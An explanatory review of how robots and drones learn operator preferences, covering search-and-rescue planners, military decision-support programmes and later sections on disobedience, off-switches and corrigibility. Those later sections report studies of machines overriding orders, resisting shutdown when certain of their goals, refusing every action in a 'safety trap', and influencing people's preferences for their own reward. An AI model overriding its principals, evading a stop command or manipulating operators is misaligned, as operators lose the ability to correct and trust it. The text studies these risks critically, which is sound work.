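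A robot can learn what its operator wants by asking over whatever communication link exists. In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) designed an underwater robot that sends its operator queries and uses the answers to decide where to take pictures next. Ray and colleagues object that yes-or-no answers severely limit what an operator can express.

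### Learning from small edits to a plan

At Oregon State University, Somers and Hollinger, in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, let the operator teach by improving a proposed plan. Their example is an underwater glider that collects measurements for a scientist, who wants useful data but no collisions with ships. The software draws a path on a map, the scientist moves one point, and the software compares the two paths:

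new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of the edited path − features of the proposed path)

Suppose the reconnaissance drone starts with weights of −0.5 on exposure and −0.5 on time, and proposes the fast route. The operator only needs to improve this route, not find the best one, and drags one point under the trees. This cuts exposure by 1 and adds 0.5 to the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become −0.6 and −0.45, which is equivalent to w = 0.57.

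Mistaken edits cause trouble especially late in training, because once the plan is nearly right, most edits that still change the weights are errors. Somers and Hollinger therefore keep every estimate of the weights and use the centre of a bell curve fitted to them, or the median when there are only a few. If successive edits give w = 0.57, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.20, where the last is a mistake, the basic method uses 0.20, while the median is about 0.59.

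In simulations, this version learned the right weights in 10 to 15 edits. An operator could not make that many during a busy mission, but could reasonably make them before launch. However, the person making the edits saw a map that already combined risk and information using the correct weights, so the test measured how well the software recovered a goal already displayed to that person.

Somers and Hollinger then taught the software their own preferences and sent a survey vehicle across a reservoir in California. When they asked for deep, cool water, the balance of depth and temperature along the vehicle's path matched the learned weights to within 1%. But deep water in that lake is usually cooler, so a path that only sought depth would have done well on both. When they asked for water 6 metres deep at 27°C, the learned ratio between the two was 2.56, but the software's path achieved only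 1.56 and a person's path 1.50. The similarity between the two paths is more encouraging than the match with the learned weights, but the researchers were the only experts in the test.

The Oregon State thesis *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy* adds a second method, in which the operator rates and ranks whole plans. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (2024) adjusts the robots' objective so that their planner produces the paths the supervisors want. Suggestions from several supervisors can conflict, so the method also looks for trade-offs between them. The evidence for it comes from numerical simulations.

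### From sketches and statements to a reward map

Two University of Colorado projects let rescuers describe the ground instead of editing a path. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and the 2026 study developed it into tablet software. Both divide the map into cells 100 metres wide and use public map data to find how close each cell is to a road, trail, building, stream, body of water or tree cover. The software scores closeness as exp(−distance / cell width), which is 1 on a trail, 0.37 at 100 metres and 0.14 at 200 metres.

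The operator can add three kinds of input:

- A sketch with a statement, such as an outline labelled "southern valley" and the instruction "go inside". This creates a new feature, the probability that the phrase fits a given cell. Phrases such as "north of" therefore have soft edges.
- A priority, such as trails, which raises the starting weight of that feature.
- Points on the map that the drone should visit or avoid.

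A cell's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. In the 2026 software, the starting weight is 0 for a mapped feature, 1.5 for a statement and 6 for a priority. The table shows what happens when an operator says "go inside the southern valley" and then makes trails a priority.

| Cell | Reward after the statement | Reward after the priority |
|---|---|---|
| In the valley, on a trail | 1.5 | 7.5 |
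| In the valley, 100 m from a trail | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Outside the valley, on a trail | 0 | 6.0 |

The third cell now outranks the second, although the operator may have meant only the trails in the valley. A weighted sum cannot represent a preference for trails in one area only unless the operator adds a feature for it. The operator can correct the map by making the valley a priority too, or by marking points to avoid.

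The software uses the points to adjust the weights, with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. It calculates the chance that an operator marks a cell "visit" rather than "avoid" as 1 / (1 + exp(−reward)), then adjusts this for a 10% chance that the operator meant the opposite. For a reward of 1.5, the adjusted chance is 75%. The software finds the most probable set of weights and approximates the uncertainty around it with a bell curve.

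Each cell's reward then has its own uncertainty. Suppose the operator's points have reduced the variance of the trail weight to 0.5 but give no information about lakes, whose weight still has a variance of 8. A reward that depends only on the trail has a variance of 0.5, and one that depends only on the lake has a variance of 8. However, the planners in both studies used only the estimated rewards. The tablet shows these as circles and leaves out the uncertainty to keep the display simple. A later version could use the variance to decide which part of the map to ask about.

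### Simulated searches

In the 2023 study, five members of the Boulder Emergency Squad marked paper maps for a search for a missing fisherman. The researchers converted the marks into reward maps and ran 400 simulated drone searches with each rescuer's map. The drone lost 1 point per step, gained 1,000 for finding the man, and received each map cell's reward the first time it entered that cell. The reward for finding him had to be larger than any cell's reward, because otherwise the drone might have visited the areas the rescuers preferred and ignored signs of where he was.

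In 57.6% of runs, the drone found him before its battery ran low, compared with 39.1% for a standard search that visited the marked points, swept the sketched areas in parallel lines and then swept everything else. The improvement ranged from 5 percentage points with one rescuer's input to 31 with another's.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the rescuers' preferences. The new planner also used data on trails and streams and updated its estimate of the man's location during the flight. Ray and colleagues report no test of that planner without the rescuers' input. The man's simulated locations came from a model informed by the squad's chief, so they probably suited the judgement of people who had worked with the chief. Ray and colleagues also claim plans 15 times more efficient than current methods, but they measured efficiency by the reward from the rescuers' maps, which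 only the new planner was designed to maximise.

### Ten experts and a tablet

In the 2026 study, ten public safety experts with a median of 13.5 years' experience used the tablet to plan the search for the backpacker over 39 square kilometres. The researchers compared the resulting maps with maps produced by inverse reinforcement learning, which inferred weights from flight paths the experts drew.

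| Measure | Sketches, statements and points | Drawn flight paths |
|---|---|---|
| Match with features the expert listed freely (best = 1) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Match with the expert's ranking of given features (best = 1) | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Agreement on which of two flights was better | 57% | 49% |
| Error on 21 locations the expert rated (best = 0) | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| Computing time | 1.7 s | 14.0 s |

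Neither method matched the experts closely. The difference between the methods was significant but tiny on the first measure, and not significant on the second and third. The large difference in location error may be partly because Ray and colleagues divided each squared error by the software's own variance, so greater uncertainty can improve a method's score.

The evidence for savings in effort is more convincing. The new method needed less than 2% as many points on the map, and one expert said it "lets me be more of a searcher than a pilot". The mean usability score was 73 out of 100, above the typical score of about 68, although confidence in using the system was the lowest-rated item. Most of the experts had spent less than an hour using the system.

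The experts used the software in very different ways. One gave a single statement, two priorities and six points, while another gave nine statements, ten priorities and 190 points. To keep the drone in the southern valley, some told it to go there and others told it to avoid the northern one. Two people found it confusing that they could express the same preference in several ways. The experts also cared about peaks and ridges, but the software had no features for them.

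No-fly areas need care in this software because each one is a strongly weighted instruction to stay outside, which a large enough reward could outweigh. In one published example, the simulated drone flew through a forbidden area to follow a trail when it used weights learned from drawn paths. The new method kept the drone out, but doesn't guarantee that it will always stay out. The study did not include a real aircraft.

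### Advice for ground vehicles

PATH, the off-road system described earlier, combines five candidate cost maps and five speed maps according to the driver's questionnaire answers. For one patch of ground, the costs might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the speeds might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second.

| Setting | Cost used | Speed used |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Average of all five: 0.3 | Highest: 1.1 |
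| Neutral | Average of the top three: 0.4 | Middle: 0.7 |
| Cautious | Highest: 0.7 | Lowest: 0.4 |

A cautious driver's route therefore avoids ground that even one of the five maps rates as bad.

Meng and colleagues collected 225 runs from 15 people who drove a vehicle remotely over a hillside near Beijing. They tested the software on drivers who had not helped to train it. On average, the fast setting's routes were 0.17 metres from the fast driver's and 0.58 metres from the cautious driver's. The cautious setting's routes were 0.15 metres from the cautious driver's and 0.61 metres from the fast driver's. Methods that ignored preferences produced routes 0.36 to 0.39 metres from the drivers' own. The results fit the theory well, but the test group had only one driver of each type.

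The fall in mean workload from 34.7 to 22.2 is weaker evidence than it looked earlier. The drivers rated the workload they expected, first without advice and then after reviewing the recommended routes and speeds. Because they all gave the ratings in this order, the second could be lower because they were more familiar with the task or could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Ratings of expected workload also don't show how hard it is to follow advice while driving. A better experiment would have people drive with advice fitted to them and with advice fitted to the opposite type, in random order.

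The US Army Research Laboratory planned to have robots learn from speech instead. In Hayes and Marge's design, "No, robot do X" counts as criticism and "Yes, robot do Y next" as approval. They restricted people to such explicit phrases because ordinary commands are ambiguous. If someone sends a robot into a room and then tells it to face a crate, the second command could be a correction or the next step. Their 2020 paper presents the plan without results.

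### An automated pilot at sea

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, tested how much a machine should do unprompted. In a Georgia Tech flight simulator, operators who weren't pilots worked with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission. Flying over enemy ships damaged the aircraft. One version followed waypoints, so the operator had to step in to avoid the ships. The other avoided them by itself, using control barrier functions, which are mathematical limits on commands that keep the aircraft out of unsafe areas.

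The second version reduced damage and made the team's performance more predictable, but missions took longer. Whether this is an improvement depends on the operator's priorities. If avoiding 1 unit of exposure adds 1.5 units of time, the trade is worthwhile only for an operator with w above 0.6. The experiment compared two fixed behaviours, so it shows why such a preference matters but did not test whether a machine can learn it. Participants viewed the automated pilot positively when it succeeded and adjusted their trust when it failed.

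### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies choices such as which casualty to treat first. DARPA (2022) started it for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Because researchers can't test software against agreed right answers for these decisions, they measure how closely its decisions match those of a particular person. The programme seeks to build trust, which its manager, Turek (2024), defines as willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

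To match a person, the software needs a description of how decision-makers differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset of triage scenarios, each testing one attribute with answers that express a high or low level of it. *ALIGN* (2025) lists the dataset's six attributes, which include risk aversion, fairness and focus on protocol, and uses instructions to steer a language model towards them. A later evaluation used four other attributes: how much a medic considers patients' responsibility for what happened, favours members of the medic's own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

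Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's method, in which a language model scores how strongly each option expresses each attribute. Software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.7 for searching and 0.2 for favouring their own unit. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.3 differs from this profile by 0.3 in total, while one that scores 0.1 and 0.2 differs by 0.6, so the software picks the first. Because this rule matches target levels instead of maximising a score, it can choose a compromise that no weighted sum would select, such as the middle route in the earlier example.

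In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the programme's evaluation with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants took a test of their own attributes, then saw decisions from software matched to them, an unmatched baseline and software matched to a very different profile. They trusted software more when its decisions resembled theirs, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

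Participants who delegated chose the matched software over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. This measures their preference between two machines, not the share of decisions they would delegate. Kitware's target for this preference in the second phase is 85%, up from 60%. However, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much larger change.

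The attribute scores also predicted some of what participants did in a virtual reality emergency, including the order in which they treated people, so they reflect more than questionnaire answers. The trust results don't show that matched software improves care, because a medic may trust software that shares their blind spots. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes a plan to move from small units to mass-casualty events in the second phase. That phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware, extends the work to cybersecurity.

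### A simulated team that learns together

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a person and a machine that learn from each other. The study has no human participants. Equations describe how expertise, trust, workload and other quantities change, and the researchers chose the starting values and coefficients. For example:

change in the machine's authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

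With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. In an imagined cyberattack on a city's air defences, the score that weighed military advantage against civilian harm was positive for only 44% of the planning period. Different coefficients could give a very different figure. Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective partly because the machine loses authority under uncertainty, in line with military doctrine, but the equation above already builds in that loss. The model may be useful for choosing what to measure in an exercise, but it isn't evidence about how soldiers behave.

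### Approving a system that keeps learning

If a system continues to learn after approval, the version in use is no longer exactly the one that was tested. The US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (revised January 2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic testing before use. It also requires retesting after later changes, to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the policy gives machine learning as an example of a cause of such changes. On a strict reading, a weapon that adjusted its own behaviour after every mission would have to be retested each time.

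The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the reconnaissance drone, but anyone approving the drone would face the same problem. How much they could test in advance depends on what the system changes:

| System | What changes | What testers could check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| PATH | One preference number | Everything, because the number can only select one of five settings |
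| Somers and Hollinger's planner | A few weights | A sample from an approved range |
| Ray and colleagues' 2026 software | Many weights, plus features drawn for each mission | Limits that the planner must obey on any map |
| Predictive Preference Learning | The policy itself | Only the version before it learns |

In the Colorado software, the expert who gave nine statements created a map with 15 weights, including those for the six mapped features. Testing every combination at just three levels per weight would take over 14 million tests. However, the software doesn't save an operator's preferences from one calculation to the next, so a wrong estimate doesn't carry over to later missions.

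Testers could approve a planner for a range of weights and let it learn only within that range, like the limits a commander could set. They could hold back changes to a neural network until the new version had passed the same tests as the old one. The drone would adapt more slowly, but its operators would know they were using a tested version.

Testing alone doesn't satisfy the requirement for human judgement. Suppose a weapon uses the recommendations its operator accepts to learn how much risk to bystanders the operator will tolerate. Like the drone that recommended the valley, it could record a preference when the operator had only deferred to it. Even if it predicted the operator's decision accurately, the operator would not have judged the case at hand.

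### What is in use?

Rescue teams already fly drones routinely. The Boulder Emergency Squad had flown them for more than eight years when its members took part in the 2023 study. But the automated flight modes in use at the time followed waypoints or swept an area in a fixed pattern. They did not infer the operator's preferences.

As far as public information shows, none of the preference-learning systems in this section has entered service, though classified programmes may have gone further. The Oregon State vehicle surveyed part of a lake for its developers, and the Colorado researchers have not yet tested their tablet software with an aircraft. DARPA says In the Moment will inform future operational systems if the underlying technology succeeds. The OFFSET swarm and the Air Force's drone wingmen are closer to military use, but published accounts describe them carrying out commands, not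 learning an individual operator's preferences.

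## When should a system not follow the preferences it has learned?

Even a perfect estimate of w tells the drone only how its operator likes missions flown. The operator also gives orders, the mission has a purpose, and safety rules forbid some actions whatever anybody prefers. Any two of these four can conflict:

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference and order | An operator who favours the valley misreads the map and orders the fast route. |
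| Preference and mission | The operator favours the valley, but the pictures are useless unless they arrive before a convoy reaches the bridge. |
| Preference and safety rule | The operator likes a short cut that crosses a hospital. |
| Order and mission | The operator orders the drone home a minute before it reaches the bridge, wrongly thinking the battery is low. |
| Order and safety rule | The operator orders the drone to descend through a power line that isn't visible on the screen. |
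| Mission and safety rule | The only route that delivers the pictures in time crosses the hospital. |

A learned preference should normally give way to orders, the mission and approved rules. People actually decided those, whereas the preference is an estimate of what the operator would choose. The system should use it to settle what those people left open, such as the route to the bridge. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers who sometimes prefer to roll through a stop sign, and says an automated car should come to a full stop anyway.

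Conflicts among the other three are harder to resolve. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of guide dogs, which learn to refuse an order to step forward when a vehicle is close. Mirsky also imagines a car that breaks the speed limit because its passenger needs urgent medical care. An organisation that doesn't want the machine to make that judgement can decide in advance who may authorise an exception.

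### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as two players who both receive the person's reward. The person knows the reward weights, and the robot starts with only a prior over them. On each turn, both see the situation, act, and see what the other did. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of that reward. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring that person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

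Because both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach. In one example, the person can make two office supplies in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

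Operators may do the same. An operator who knows that the drone is learning might fly deeper into the valley than necessary in order to teach it, and software that assumed the operator was only doing the task would overestimate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect this. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that simply did the task well.

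The best solution assumes that the person and the robot follow a coordinated plan, which the researchers call infeasible in practice. It also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the approach to building in Minecraft, where 16 people tried a helper that couldn't see the structure they were meant to build.

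### The argument against obeying every order

If an order is evidence about what a person values, a robot might do better by acting on all the evidence than by carrying out the latest order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turn this into a proof. They define the autonomy advantage as

advantage = expected reward of the robot's own choice − expected reward of the ordered action

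An obedient robot always has an advantage of zero. A robot that updates its beliefs correctly after each order and picks the action with the highest expected reward never has a negative advantage. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

Suppose the drone has learned from many missions that its operator has w = 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this operator will order the fast route by mistake 23% of the time. A drone that always obeys averages −1.68. One that always takes the valley scores −1.4, which is 0.28 better, but it disobeys almost one order in four. The potential gain from disobeying grows as people make more mistakes, although those mistakes also make the robot slower to learn their preferences.

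The proof is sound, but it assumes that the robot's model contains the person's true preferences. Suppose the operator orders the fast route because a medical helicopter is landing in the valley, and the reward function has no term for other aircraft. The drone treats the order as a slip and flies into the valley. If the danger to the helicopter deserves a further penalty of 10, overriding that order lowers the true reward by 8.8, while overriding a real slip raises it by 1.2. Disobedience then increases the average reward only if slips outnumber such orders by more than seven to one.

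Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than obedient ones. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each could be the best choice under some set of weights. If too many could not, it keeps obeying. For example, no value of w can explain an order to take a route with a time cost and an exposure cost of 3.5 each, because both original routes are better on both counts. The test improved results in simulation, but it would not detect that the helicopter is a missing feature, since a high weight on time also explains an order to take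 the fast route.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better, but no people took part in their tests. Bhat and Shi describe their experiments as extending this work to human subjects. However, their software only made recommendations, so the experiments don't show what happens when a machine overrides an order.

### Who answers for an override?

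If the drone disobeys and someone is hurt, it is unclear who is responsible, because the operator gave a different order and the drone learned its weights after the designer delivered it. Mirsky treats this problem as unresolved and proposes that human designers keep control of the thresholds at which a machine may override people. This is easier for safety rules than for preferences, because somebody approved the minimum battery level and can answer for it, while the drone inferred that w = 0.8 without anyone's approval. That is a good reason to let the drone refuse an order because of an approved rule, but not because of a learned preference.

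Before refusing, a system should usually offer an alternative. In a framework Mirsky describes, the machine compares the person's likely plan with both the immediate goal and its standing duties. If these conflict, it can ask a question or propose another plan, and it overrides the person only if necessary. For example, a guide robot might be able to follow an instruction to turn safely but detect that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage. It can then suggest another route before they reach the crossing.

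A system can also keep refusing forever. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) studies a person who proposes actions and a machine that can only obey or refuse. The machine earns 1 point for each harmful action it blocks and loses 1 for each harmless action it blocks. The best strategies reach the goal if a safe path exists. But the players can be in a "safety trap", where no safe action leads towards the goal and the machine can keep earning points by blocking harmful proposals. A drone in this position should report that it can't complete the mission safely, but it might instead refuse every route until its battery ran down. The analysis assumes that the machine always recognises harm and that the surroundings don't change, and nobody has yet tested it with people.

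### The right to stop the system

An operator may order a system to stop because its software is wrong, which makes this order different from an order to take a particular route. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why uncertainty can give a robot a reason to accept an order to stop. Suppose a drone calculates a 60% chance that continuing is worth 1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1, while stopping is worth 0. Always continuing is worth 0.2 on average. If the operator stops every bad flight and no good ones, leaving the decision to the operator is worth 0.6 on average.

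This reason no longer applies if the operator makes the wrong decision more than 40% of the time, or if the drone is certain that continuing is right. In the second case, an operator who sometimes makes mistakes could only lower the score. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

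Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a shutdown order should work even when the programmers have made a mistake. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a wrong sign. In half of those cases, the robot ignores the order and loses 50 points. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points, enough to make it negative whatever the person does. If the robot always obeys a shutdown order without consulting its reward function, the person can achieve an average of +0.9 points.

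Carey's objection is convincing, since an emergency stop is most needed when the estimate of the operator's wishes is wrong. Adding the stop to the reward function as another term is also unreliable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five properties that earlier researchers required of a system that accepts correction.

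Even a built-in stop command fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. A drone trained to minimise takeovers might learn to fly where the radio link is poor, so the designer has to limit where the drone may go as well as how it responds to the command. For an aircraft, stopping must mean something safe, such as hovering or returning home, rather than switching off the motors. Someone who is allowed to stop a system need not be allowed to take control of it. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over in snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

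### Liking a teammate and doing well with it

If people like machines that help them succeed, designers might be able to use operators' preferences as a stand-in for performance. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, with 241 people and the card game Hanabi. Players cooperate to lay cards in order, but they can't see their own cards and can give each other only a few permitted hints.

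Each person played four games with one AI partner and four with another, out of eight types, and rated each partner's teamwork. The researchers had already measured how the AI agents behaved when they played with one another. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the ratings, with and without an agent that moved at random:

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
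|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Coordination between one player's action and the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

When the random agent is excluded, a team's score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. The coordination measure accounts for about 11%. Visible blunders also seemed to matter. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable, and of the presses that came after the AI played a card, 43% were for a card that it had enough information to identify as unplayable.

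The study doesn't show which behaviour people like. Each behavioural measure had only one value per agent, so with seven agents a correlation could easily reflect some other difference between them. The coordination figure also comes from a more flexible type of curve than the others, and not every behavioural measure did better than the score. The evidence is stronger that a good score doesn't guarantee a good rating, since two agents that scored best with unrelated AI partners received low ratings from people.

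Operator approval and mission results are poor substitutes for each other. A drone trained only on approval might avoid a useful manoeuvre that looks like a mistake, such as flying past the bridge to photograph it with the sun behind. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents not to make such moves or explaining the moves beforehand. Explaining is better for a drone because it preserves the useful manoeuvre. Designers should also record ratings and results separately to notice if one improves at the expense of the other.

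*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) supports the doubt about agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves. In the experiment, 62 students herded simulated cattle with an artificial partner. Coordination was most like that between two people when the partner followed simple rules taken from human behaviour, and least like it when the partner had trained with copies of itself.

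### Does it help if the person adapts?

A team can also work well together because the person adapts to the system. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma et al., 2023) defines human flexibility as the set of policies a person is willing to follow. A flexible operator might be willing to fly ahead of the drone or behind it, while an inflexible one would only fly ahead.

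Researchers asked 20 people to cook and deliver soup with a helper in a computer game. When people could choose how to work, only two of the six who used the bowl the helper passed them finished, while all ten who fetched their own bowl did. When the researchers gave people a fixed strategy instead, everyone finished, the average time was 46 seconds instead of 93, and people reported less mental demand and frustration. Part of the benefit probably came from being told what to do rather than from the lack of flexibility.

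The researchers tested learning separately from the game, using simulated people in driving and walking tasks and a robot that learned from comparisons. The robot learned less well when the simulated person picked one of three policies at random for each attempt than when the person always followed the same one. It did much worse when it had no access to the person's actions and had to assume random ones.

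These results suggest that a person whose behavior keeps changing at random makes learning harder. The simulations didn't include anyone who adapted to the robot by noticing what it did well and settling into a complementary role, which might make learning easier. The robot also had to work with all three policies, which is harder than finding one that suited both partners.

A system can also mistake an operator's adaptations for preferences. If a drone turns slowly, the operator may start every turn early to compensate. Software that learns a preference for early turns from the log will then apply it to a more agile drone.

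### When the system changes the operator

A system that learns from its operator also affects what the operator does next. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated car that always yields, which may lead nearby drivers to become more aggressive. The paper defines influence as a change in a person's behaviour that increases the robot's own reward, so influence need not benefit the person.

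People often adapt in return. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), an earlier paper from the group, found that a common method for influencing people became less effective as they learned to anticipate the robot, and that making the robot less predictable helped preserve its influence. The 2025 method instead estimates how each person is adapting. It maintained influence better than existing methods over more than 25 interactions, in one study of 11 people with a drone and another of 20 people in a driving simulator. These studies measured changes in behaviour, not in what people wanted. An operator's own drone should not become unpredictable to keep its influence, because the operator needs to know what it will do.

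A planner that maximised the operator's future satisfaction could gain by changing the operator's preferences. At w = 0.5, both of the drone's routes score −2, but at w = 0 or w = 1 the preferred route would score −1, so the planner would do better by pushing the operator towards either extreme.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can unintentionally reward this kind of influence. The paper compares eight ways of defining what a system should do when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. For example, judging the drone by the operator's original weights removes the incentive to change them, but also ignores an operator who has become more cautious for a good reason, such as a debriefing about new enemy weapons.

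The safest approach is to have the drone plan with the operator's current preference weights, without rewarding the planner for changing them. The planner can still influence those preferences by accident. An operator who sees only valley routes can't discover that they like the faster route, so the software should sometimes show both, preferably in a simulator.

### Practical safeguards

Designers have several ways to limit the harm from a wrong or outdated preference, but few have evidence behind them.

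| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits that learning can't change | Small tests with people in simulators |
| Confirmation before a large update | None in the experiments described here |
| Expiry of old preferences | None in the experiments described here |
| Logs | Companies keep them, but their effect on learned preferences is untested |
| Return to default behaviour | Indirect evidence that a good default works well |

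Karagulle and colleagues built fixed limits into how a car scores its options. Each traffic rule gets a margin, which is positive if the car keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The software multiplies each margin by a learned positive weight, and in the simplest case the overall score is the lowest weighted margin. Suppose the same method scores two drone routes. One has margins of 0.2 for its distance from a hospital and 0.6 for spare battery, and the other has −0.1 and 0.9. The first route's score is positive and the second's is negative, whatever the weights. With an ordinary weighted sum, a weight of 1 on distance and 10 on battery would give scores of 6.2 and 8.9, so the drone would choose the route too close to the hospital.

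In a pilot with eight people and two simulated driving situations, this method predicted preferences about as well as existing ones. The existing methods usually chose unsafe behaviour when it was available, and this one did not. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the approach to robots and Formula 1. The guarantee covers only the rules as written and the measurements the software receives, so it won't help if the car fails to detect a stop sign. Agbeyibor and colleagues' flight simulator experiment also supports fixed limits.

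Confirmation works best if it depends on what an update would change. Even a small change in w, from 0.45 to 0.55, switches the drone's route. The software should compare the new value with the last one the operator confirmed, because otherwise many small updates could add up to a large one unnoticed. It should also show the operator both routes and ask them to choose, since a trusting operator might just agree with "You seem to prefer cover. Is that right?" An undo button would also help, because the Porsche drivers found it hard to reverse accidental inputs.

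How quickly a preference should expire depends on what it concerns. Comfort settings can probably last for months, since the drivers' discomfort stayed fairly stable for a year, but a preference for speed during a rescue should end with the rescue. If an answer loses half its influence every ten missions, one from 30 missions ago counts an eighth as much as a new one. As old answers lose influence, the estimate should return to the organisation's tested default rather than to a prior that treats every weight as equally likely.

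Logs should contain the original choices and corrections, with the time, the person in control and the reason for any refusal. If an operator later explains that a gun position caused one of the takeovers, the software can remove that takeover and recalculate w, which it can't do if it has stored only the final value of w. An investigator can also use these records to find out whether the drone followed an order, a rule or an inference.

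Returning to default behaviour lets the mission continue with weights that the organisation has already tested. Switching may do little harm if the default is as good as the one in Bhat and Shi's first experiment, but it could do much more for an operator with unusual preferences. The operator should be able to switch without giving a reason. As with a handover between operators, the drone should normally apply the new weights from its next decision.
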